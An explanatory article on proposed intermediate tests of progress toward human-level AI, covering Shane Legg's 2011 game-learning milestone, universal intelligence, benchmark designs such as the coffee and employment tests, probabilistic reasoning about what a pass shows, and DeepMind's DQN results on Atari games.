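# Intermediate tests of progress toward human-level AI: games, transfer and researchers' forecasts

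## What an intermediate test is, and the milestone Shane Legg named in 2011

Human-level AI means, roughly, a machine that can do the range of mental work a typical person can do. Researchers disagree about how far off it is, and intermediate tests are one way to look for evidence. An intermediate test is a task short of human-level AI that someone proposes as a sign of progress toward it. Many of these tests are games. Researchers also give dates and probabilities for reaching human-level AI and the steps before it, and anyone can check those forecasts once the dates have passed.

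Researchers define "human-level" differently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive, uses the term for AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and distinguishes several variants. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines a closely related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as programs that perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. Read literally, that standard is higher, because "any human" includes the best specialist in each field. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a phrase from earlier writers, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Shane Legg, a computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called "human level" a rather vague term in 2011, since a machine will be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

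If the goal is this blurry, people may disagree about whether it has been reached. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI had happened when it did. Tests that a system can pass earlier are also useful in practice because researchers need to know whether this year's system is better than last year's.

Alan Turing's 1950 conversation test does not measure partial progress, because a machine either fools the human judges in a typed conversation or fails to. Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote in *Universal Intelligence* that the test could offer researchers little guidance when every system of the time was far from passing it. The result also depends on the judges. One judge mistook a human for a machine, thinking no person could know so much about Shakespeare.

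### Agents, actions and rewards

The vocabulary of game-based tests comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour gets good results. The agent is the program or person making the choices, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment and responds with an action. The reward is a number indicating how well things are going, and the agent aims to collect as much of it as it can over time.

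Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses, before they settle, how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 every round, which wins an average of 50 cents. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so an agent that keeps guessing 1 earns half of what it could. The agent isn't told about the bias, so it has to learn from earlier rounds to change its guess.

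The test uses a reward signal because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions. Animal trainers use food for the same reason. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the drawback that a single score reflects both how well an agent works out the task and how well it can do it. An agent that scores badly may lack the skill, or it may never have discovered what earned the reward.

The length of a test can also change which agent looks like the better learner. In another of their examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and keeps using it. A second agent spends 80 rounds exploring, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round after that. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with about 90 to the second's 36, but behind after 1,000 rounds, with about 900 to 936.

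### The interview of 2011

In 2011 Alexander Kruel emailed a list of questions to AI researchers to find out how academics saw the risks from AI. One of those who answered was Legg, who had finished a doctoral thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and had worked with Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of very intelligent agents. Kruel's last question was whether Legg could think of a milestone after which he would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years.

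Legg called this a difficult question. His milestone was a machine that learns "a really wide range of games" by taking in a stream of perceptions and producing a stream of outputs, and that can "transfer understanding across games". At that point, he wrote, "I think we'll be getting close."

That sentence contains several conditions, and a system can meet some without meeting the others. The machine has to learn the games, so a hand-written chess program does not count, however well it plays. The range of games also has to be really wide, but Legg did not give a number or say whether ten similar card games would count separately.

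The phrase about perceptual streams most naturally means that the machine receives the game as a person does, as a flow of images and perhaps sound, and responds with something like joystick movements. If the program instead receives a list of the pieces, their positions and the legal moves, its programmer has already done the perceiving and part of the understanding.

Transfer is a separate requirement from range. A program that learned fifty games but wiped its memory before each one would have range, but the fiftieth game would take it as long as if it had never played any other. A person who has played one platform game starts the next one expecting that pits are bad and that ladders go up. Legg wanted a machine that carries over what it has learned in a similar way.

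Legg did not specify how well the machine should play, how long it may practise, or how much earlier games should help with later ones. Anyone turning his sentence into a test has to settle these points, and two people could settle them so differently that one considers the milestone reached while the other thinks it is years away.

He also did not accept the five years. Kruel had asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, but Legg said only "getting close", which sets no deadline. If a machine met every condition and human-level AI were still missing a decade later, that would not contradict his answer.

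### Why games, and why many of them

Legg gave no reasons in the interview, but his earlier work suggests some. After collecting around 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, he and Hutter settled on one of their own: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter then turned this into a formula, which they call universal intelligence:

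$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent under test, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score, a single number.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The cap keeps the sum finite. It also removes the problem of when to stop counting, because each environment's own schedule of rewards fixes how much early success is worth.
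- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them all. A long random string has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

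The formula adds up the agent's expected reward in every possible environment, giving more weight to simpler environments.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose to weight by simplicity because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as part of being intelligent. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

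The formula gives specialized systems very low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would collect a high reward in chess and almost none elsewhere, and chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation. The learner ranks higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. Someone who thinks about intelligence this way would not take superhuman play at one game as a sign that human-level AI is close, and would want to test a system on a very large number of games.

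Reinforcement learning was a contested choice at the time. In a comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that many people had told him over the years that the approach had nothing to do with AGI. He replied that the brain appears to use a form of it, which he considered a good hint that it can be part of a workable design.

The preference for simplicity is easier to dispute than the range of environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because different weights can reverse the ranking of two agents.

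The scale also has no defined score for human level. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score very well compared with some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Ying and colleagues object that a universal distribution of tasks puts most of its weight on games that no human would build or enjoy. They would rather sample from the games that people design for other people, and compare the machine with a typical human player given the same amount of play. Legg's 2011 answer seems closer to their proposal than to his own formula, if he meant "games" in the ordinary sense.

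### From the formula to a sample of tasks

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real agent. The sum has infinitely many terms, and even a single weight can't be computed in general. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, presenting universal intelligence as a definition and leaving a workable test for later. They compared it to randomness in mathematics, where nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so people check for many patterns and accept that they may have missed one.

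The same approach works for agents, and Legg tried it in the year of the interview. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated programs at random, treated each one as an environment, let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of rounds and averaged the rewards:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the sampled programs and $\hat{V}$ is the reward that the agent collected in one trial. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a given program, so short programs turn up more often and the formula no longer needs explicit weights. The programs were in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for randomness. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a round, but about 90% stayed within that limit. They also ran every program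 twice, the second time with the sign of the rewards reversed. This reduced the noise and means that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

What such a test measures depends on the language of the programs. Legg and Veness note that a language in which lists are easy to describe would produce many tasks about lists, and one suited to logical rules would produce tasks about rules. A very simple language like theirs leads to small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. They also considered a richer language with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would bring the tasks closer to the real world but be far harder to develop. Video games are a natural next step because many of them already contain space and some rough physics, come with a score that can serve as the reward, and have already been built by others.

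### The proto-AGI prediction

Legg reviewed his predictions on his blog each year. On 31 December 2011 he kept his estimate of the second half of the 2020s for human-level AI. He also expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. He described it as a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed". It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

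This prediction differs from the milestone in the interview. It has a deadline, and it includes sound and language, which a machine does not need in many games. It does not mention transfer, although solving new problems comes close to it. The required level is low, since Legg put the word "basic" before each of the four abilities. But he wrote of "a system", so a separate speech recogniser and walking robot would not together satisfy the prediction. The requirement for a single system is probably the hardest part, and it is why some readers have since pointed to Gato, a single DeepMind network from 2022, as the best match for his description.

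## Which tests have been proposed, and what passing one would show

Other researchers have proposed tests that settle some of the points Legg's milestone left open. Some are single tests that a system either passes or fails. Others define named levels, from weak to superhuman. Recent proposals also include profiles, which score a system separately on memory, reasoning, perception and other abilities.

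### Single hurdles

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap for their field. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, published the outcome as a set of "scenarios", each of which combines some tasks with a setting to do them in. They count seven scenarios but describe six:

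- In general video-game learning, the system plays a wide range of games, including some that its developers did not know about before the contest. It receives the picture and sound, works a simulated controller and has no access to the game's internal state. The game's score reaches it as a signal of pain or pleasure. Testers record how long it takes to learn as well as how well it plays.
- In preschool learning, a robot or a character in a virtual world does what young children do, such as building with blocks, and takes versions of psychologists' tests for children. In one of these, Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to answer where Sam thinks the ball is.
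- In reading comprehension, the system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and sits the usual assessments.
- In story or scene comprehension, it retells a written story in another form, such as a film sequence, or describes a cartoon in words.
- In school learning, it joins a real high-school class as a figure on a screen. Hidden staff may do its speech recognition, because the scenario is about academic progress and getting on with classmates.
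- In the Wozniak test, a robot makes coffee in a house it has never seen.

The seventh is presumably Nils Nilsson's employment test, discussed below, because his name appears at full human-level AI on the article's map of milestones.

The coffee test has the most detailed rules. The robot visits a householder who has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the team. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and what it needs to make coffee, and serve the coffee to the householder's taste in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted that any robot would ever manage this. Adams and colleagues estimate that a 10-year-old could do it in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They consider the test very hard to cheat because programming the movements for every kitchen in advance would cost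 far too much.

Three years later, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) proposed a pass mark for the video-game scenario in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*. They pointed out that existing contests gave each program an exact formal description of the game, which let it simulate the result of a move before making it. Human players generally can't do this. Their contest would supply only the video and audio, accept only simulated versions of a person's input devices, and keep the games secret until the contest. They suggested that a program is at human level if its average ranking over all the games is better than that of half the human players.

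An average lets good results in some games make up for bad results in others. Suppose 99 people and one program play ten games. The program comes 10th in seven action games and last in three games that depend on reading. Its average rank is 37, which would normally put it ahead of more than half the people, so it passes without being able to read.

Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed a harder test based on employment. Adams and colleagues quote a 2005 article in which he claimed that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". His lecture slides presented this employment test alongside the Turing test and listed sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers the employment test more demanding than both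 the coffee test and AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree.

Nilsson claimed that if human-level AI exists, machines can do most paid work. The converse may not hold, because a large enough collection of special-purpose machines might do most paid work too. Nilsson argued against building such a collection and wanted general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Anyone using his test to look for general intelligence would therefore want to know whether one system had learned the jobs or engineers had built a machine for each.

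### Ladders

A hurdle gives no credit to a system that just misses it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale instead. Legg is one of the co-authors. The scale compares a system with people:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
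| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Every level above zero has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The leading language models of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI", according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025).

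*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to DeepMind's scale treating generality as a yes-or-no property. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. An agent that goes from playing one game to playing fifty may count as narrow both before and after, so DeepMind's scale could miss the kind of progress that Legg asked about in 2011.

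The levels also need tests, because nobody can say whether a system is at the 90th percentile of skilled adults until someone has chosen the tasks and given them to skilled adults.

### Profiles

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the well-educated adult as their standard for AGI, as Ying and colleagues do. They chose their tasks using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from the theory, divide each into narrower ones and describe tasks for those, many of them adapted from tests for people. Each broad ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

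They scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
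| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. One of the points GPT-5 missed is for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. This is probably the item on the list closest to learning an unfamiliar game.

The total score can be misleading. It rose by about 15 points a year, and at that rate it would reach 100% around 2028. But the score for storing new long-term memories was zero in both years, so the same kind of projection shows no progress on that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also describe workarounds that can hide a gap, such as putting a whole codebase into a model's working memory, which doesn't scale to tasks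 that build up context over weeks.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because an exceptional ability can hide one that is completely absent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because at least one of its scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition as requiring parity on every ability, in which case the total doesn't determine whether a system meets it. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

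Tests that psychologists designed for people raise a broader worry. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that they assume whoever takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who can explain the causes of a war can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday, but an examiner would have to check whether a language model can.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own profile, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Legg again a co-author. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for leaving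 out parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

Their procedure has three stages. First, testers give the system many private tasks for each faculty, none of which it has seen before, and an independent party audits the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms on each faculty.

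Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. They think a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings. This standard is strict, because a person at the median on one faculty is often below it on another. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the actual share is larger, but it must still be well below half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as capable as a typical person.

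The paper does not score any real system, and the profiles it shows are hypothetical. It identifies large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In a blog post also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, for people to build evaluations for the framework.

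### How much a pass should change an estimate

Passing a test is good evidence that human-level AI is near only if systems are much more likely to pass when human-level AI is near than when it is far off.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to human-level AI being "near", meaning within ten years. She thinks that some system will pass a certain test this year with a probability of 80% if human-level AI is near and 20% if it is far. Out of 1,000 such situations, human-level AI is near in 100, and a system passes in 80 of those. It is far in 900, and a system passes in 180 of those. That makes 260 passes, of which 80 come from the near cases:

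$$P(\text{near} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 31\%$$

Her estimate should triple, though "far" remains the better bet.

Now suppose developers train their systems for this particular test, and the chance of a pass in the far case rises from 20% to 70%. There are still 80 passes in the near cases, but there are now 630 in the far cases:

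$$P(\text{near} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.63} \approx 11\%$$

A pass now raises her estimate only from 10% to 11%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two pass probabilities, which has dropped from 4:1 to 8:7.

A failure is also evidence. In the original example, her estimate should drop from 10% to about 3% if no system passes this year. If developers have trained for the test, a failure should lower it only to about 7%.

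Passing several tests can be stronger evidence than passing one, but only if the tests are different enough. Suppose each of two tests has the original 80% chance of being passed if human-level AI is near and 20% if it is not. If passing one doesn't make passing the other more likely once we know whether human-level AI is near, two passes raise her estimate from 10% to 64%. If any system that can pass the first can also pass the second, the second pass adds nothing and her estimate should stay at 31%. This is a reason to prefer tests that require different abilities over a longer list of similar ones.

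A very hard test gives little warning. Nilsson's employment test would be close to conclusive, because a system far from human level would almost never pass it, but systems a few years short of human level would rarely pass it either. The fraction of jobs that machines can do might give more warning.

### Narrow solutions, training targets and unnecessary skills

Chess is the standard example of a task with an unexpected narrow solution. Lehman and Miikkulainen recall that people originally believed human-level chess would require human-level AI, but brute-force computation solved it with little relation to general AI. Those people had badly underestimated the probability that a machine would pass the test while human-level AI was still far off. Someone who put that probability at 2% and kept the example's other numbers would have raised their estimate that human-level AI was near from 10%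 to 82% when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it did not arrive in the following ten years.

Requiring many tasks helps, but a programmer can still write a narrow program for each one. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement", in which the system identifies the task and hands it to a specialised routine. They don't consider the risk fatal, because many of the competencies on their list involve learning, so each routine would have to learn a good deal itself. Lehman and Miikkulainen guard against this by drawing the games at random from a large library. I think keeping the games secret matters at least as much as having many of them, since nobody can write a routine for a game without knowing that it will appear.

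Tests also lose value when developers aim at them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on data very similar or identical to the test. They advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or write similar new ones. A system should score about the same on those if it has the ability, and worse if it has only practised the old questions. They treat a good score on any one dataset as necessary for an ability but usually not sufficient, since a dataset covers only part of the task it represents.

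Many people who propose tests want researchers to aim at them. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, counts a challenge as good if it helps AI researchers make progress. Brandon Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, hopes that a benchmark will direct a whole community's efforts, even toward an end that nobody can yet describe. But everyone will also train for such a test, and this can go wrong. Rohrer gives an example from outside AI, in which a company that measures its safety by the number of reported injuries gets its best result if no employee does any work.

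The remaining problem is that human-level AI might not need to pass a given test. This lowers the probability of a pass if human-level AI is near. If that probability falls from 80% to 30%, while the probability of a pass if human-level AI is far off stays at 20%, a pass raises the estimate that it is near from 10% to only 14%, and a failure lowers it to 9%. The coffee test may have this problem. A system could do the full range of human mental work without a body, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, so failing the coffee test might reflect the state of robot hands.

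Rohrer notes that people are sometimes worse than rats at weighing risk and reward, so a benchmark of machine intelligence based on maximising reward could rank rodent-level intelligence above human-level intelligence. Testing people on the same tasks would expose the mistake before anyone relied on the benchmark.

### Whether critics keep moving the bar

Defenders of AI progress often complain that critics change the test after each success. Hendrycks and colleagues call the term AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", because the criteria shift whenever specialised systems master something that people thought required human intelligence. If critics can reject any test after a machine passes it, no result could change their minds.

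The usual reply is that solving a test can reveal that it measured the wrong thing. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on AI and employment, makes the general point that we are learning "as much about the question as we are about the answer". Chess supports this reply. Before 1997 it was reasonable to be unsure whether a machine could play at championship level without general intelligence, and that year a machine did.

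Both sides can be right about different cases. Critics are justified in lowering the value of a test when they have evidence about how the system passed, such as a failure on a closely related task. Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that, according to Adams and colleagues, any frequent flier in the United States could have answered. Critics are not justified in lowering the value merely because a machine passed. They can tell the difference by writing down both pass probabilities beforehand, along with the related tasks they would expect a genuinely capable system to manage. If the system then manages those too, the critics should update their view of it.

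Some test designers allow their tests to change. Lehman and Miikkulainen want organisers to value a test's original purpose over rigid rules, so that they could change the games if someone found a shortcut. Hendrycks and colleagues fix the abilities to be tested but let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. Both policies protect against shortcuts, but they also let someone raise the difficulty until the machine fails.

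### Rohrer's criteria, applied to the video-game test

Rohrer proposed seven criteria for an AGI benchmark. The general video-game test of Lehman and Miikkulainen does fairly well on them:

| Criterion | What it requires | The video-game test |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Success solves the right problem | Partly: games call on many mental abilities, but winning them is not the final goal |
| Breadth | Success takes a broad range of problem-solving ability | Yes, if the games come from many genres |
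| Specificity | The result is a number | Yes, an average ranking |
| Low cost | Running the test is cheap | Mostly: software can run the games, but human players cost money |
| Simplicity | Someone with a secondary education can understand it | Yes |
| Range | It suits both primitive and advanced systems | Yes, if the organisers start with easy games |
| Task focus | Only performance counts, whatever the method | Yes |

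The test meets Rohrer's criterion of a numerical result less well than the table suggests. He wants a number because a pass-or-fail result is of little use for systems far from the threshold, and because researchers could follow a number over time. But an average ranking depends on who else takes part, so an unchanged program will rank lower next year if its opponents are stronger. Comparing raw scores with those of a fixed group of human players would avoid this.

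He argues that a benchmark should be inexpensive so that researchers can apply it in practice, and he suggests sharing the expense through competitions. Emulators don't remove all the costs of the video-game test. Developers can train on a game once it has appeared in a contest, so each contest needs new games and new human players to set the standard.

Rohrer wants a benchmark that gives meaningful results for systems ranging from rudimentary ones to those that exceed human performance. Lehman and Miikkulainen suggest starting with games for young children and giving weaker programs some help, such as direct access to the score. This help makes the test easier to use but changes what it measures, because a person starting an unfamiliar game has to work out what counts as progress.

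None of the seven criteria directly addresses how likely a system far from human level is to pass. Fitness and breadth come closest, and Rohrer regards extensive task-specific engineering as a kind of cheating. But a benchmark could meet all seven when it is published, and observers could still learn very little from it two years later, after every developer had trained for it.

For the video-game test, Lehman and Miikkulainen require a program to complete the games "efficiently", but they don't say how many hours it may practice each one. A program that needs a thousand times as much play as a person could still reach the same ranking.

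## Learning Atari games from the screen

When Lehman and Miikkulainen proposed their contest in 2015, many researchers were already testing programs on a fixed collection of video games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s whose titles include Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. A learning program beat a human player at three of these games in 2013, and by 2020 another had beaten a human baseline at 57. How much this progress should change forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on who the human players were and how researchers summarised the scores.

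### The Arcade Learning Environment

Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling introduced the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013. It lets a program play Atari games in an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. Two years earlier, Veness had worked with Legg on the test that used random programs as environments. The new environments were games that companies had designed for people. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for using these games: they are varied enough to require general competence, people find them challenging, and an independent party made them, so the experimenters couldn't shape the tasks to suit their own methods.

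The choice of games was close to random. The designers started from the 381 Atari 2600 games on a Wikipedia list, according to the procedure quoted in *Atari early* (Grace, 2020). They kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither adult-themed nor prototypes. From these they drew 50 at random as test games. Another five served as training games, on which researchers could adjust a program's settings before trying it on the rest. Most later comparisons use 57 games.

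The emulator produces 60 colour images a second, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The program responds with one of 18 inputs, which are the nine positions of the joystick with or without the button. Its reward is the change in the game's score. The program doesn't receive a list of objects or an explanation of the rules. This setup fits Legg's condition about perceptual streams fairly well, although the best-known experiments left out the sound.

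### One cycle of the deep Q-network

At DeepMind, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that learned seven Atari games from these images. They named it the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its core is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that training gradually changes until the outputs become useful. One cycle of the 2013 version works like this:

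1. The program takes a frame from the emulator, turns it grey, shrinks it and crops it to a square of 84 × 84 pixels that covers roughly the playing area.
2. It stacks this frame with the three before it. One image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and several in a row show both.
3. The network processes the stack. Its first layer slides 16 small filters over the images, each of which responds to some local pattern such as an edge. A second layer applies 32 filters to the results, and a third combines everything in 256 units.
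4. The network outputs one number for each action that the game allows. The number is an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can.
5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes picks one at random to find out what happens. The share of random choices starts at 100% and falls to 10% over the first million frames.
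6. The emulator repeats the chosen action for four frames, so the agent makes about 15 decisions a second. Mnih and colleagues used three frames for Space Invaders, because the lasers blink and were invisible to the agent when it received only every fourth frame.
7. The program records the reward as 1 if the score went up, −1 if it went down and 0 if it stayed the same.
8. It stores the stack of frames, the action, the reward and the next stack in a replay memory, which covers the most recent million frames.
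9. It draws 32 stored experiences at random, uses them to adjust the weights, and starts again.

The replay memory gives the network more varied data than it would get by learning from frames in order. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and new experience depends on how the agent currently plays. If it rates moving left as the best action, nearly all its new experience will come from the left side of the screen. Drawing at random from the memory mixes older and newer experience, and the program can use each stored experience many times.

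Mnih and colleagues recorded every reward as 1, 0 or −1, which let them use the same settings for all the games, even though some give points in ones and others in thousands. But the agent couldn't tell a large reward from a small one, which mattered later in Bowling.

### The Q-learning update

The adjustment in step 9 follows a method called Q-learning, which dates from long before DQN. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a table with one value, $Q(s,a)$, for each combination of a situation and an action. After each move it corrects one entry:

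$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

- $s$ is the situation the agent was in, and $a$ is the action it took.
- $r$ is the reward that followed.
- $s'$ is the situation the agent ended up in, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is its current estimate for the best action available there.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.
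- $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far each correction goes.

The expression in square brackets is the difference between a new target, based on the result of the latest move, and the agent's old estimate. Suppose the estimate for moving left was 2. The agent moves left, earns 1 point and reaches a situation whose best action has an estimated value of 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, which is 1.97 higher than the old estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent raises the estimate from 2 to about 2.2. Over many games, these updates spread information about a reward backwards from the moves just before it to the earlier moves that led to them.

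A table is useless for Atari because there are far too many possible screens, and the agent would almost never meet the same one twice. DQN replaces the table with the network, whose weights are written $\theta$, and changes the weights to reduce the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

averaged over the experiences it has drawn. A change in the weights affects the estimates for similar screens too, which is how the agent can handle a screen it has never met. It also creates a risk, because correcting one estimate can shift the target it is supposed to approach. Earlier researchers had found that estimates could grow without limit when they combined Q-learning with neural networks, and most had turned to simpler methods. The 2015 version of DQN therefore calculates the target with $\theta^{-}$, an older copy of the weights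 that it refreshes only from time to time.

The discount factor determines how far ahead the agent can plan. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 decisions away, or about seven seconds of play, counts for 37% of its value. A reward 1,000 decisions away counts for 0.004%, so it has almost no influence on what the agent does now.

### Results over 49 games

The 2013 agent scored higher than an expert human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong and lower on the other four games. Two years later, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Legg and colleagues extended the test to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They used one learning method with the same settings for every game, and it beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them.

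Mnih and colleagues also compared DQN with a professional games tester. On 29 games, DQN closed more than 75% of the gap between the score of random play and the tester's score, which they counted as human level or above. This threshold is lenient, since an agent can fall clearly short of the tester and still pass. DQN still fell below it on 20 games. The paper lists one of these, the shooting game River Raid, among the games in which DQN excels, although its chart ranks River Raid 13th from the bottom.

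Some of the successes were surprising. In Breakout, the agent learned to tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and knock out bricks from the back (Kumaran and Hassabis, *From Pixels to Actions*, 2015). Nobody had programmed this trick, which pays off only after a delay.

Montezuma's Revenge came last. The player explores a maze of rooms and can need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. Until then every reward is zero, so Q-learning has no reward to credit to earlier actions. Random play rarely earns those points. If they required just 10 exact choices among 18 inputs, a random player would find them about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. In the real game many different routes work, which improves the odds, but the sequence is also much longer.

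Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got around the problem by letting the agent start from points that a person had already reached. The agent did substantially better on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another game with rare rewards. This is weaker evidence about human-level AI than success from the normal start, because a person had done the exploring.

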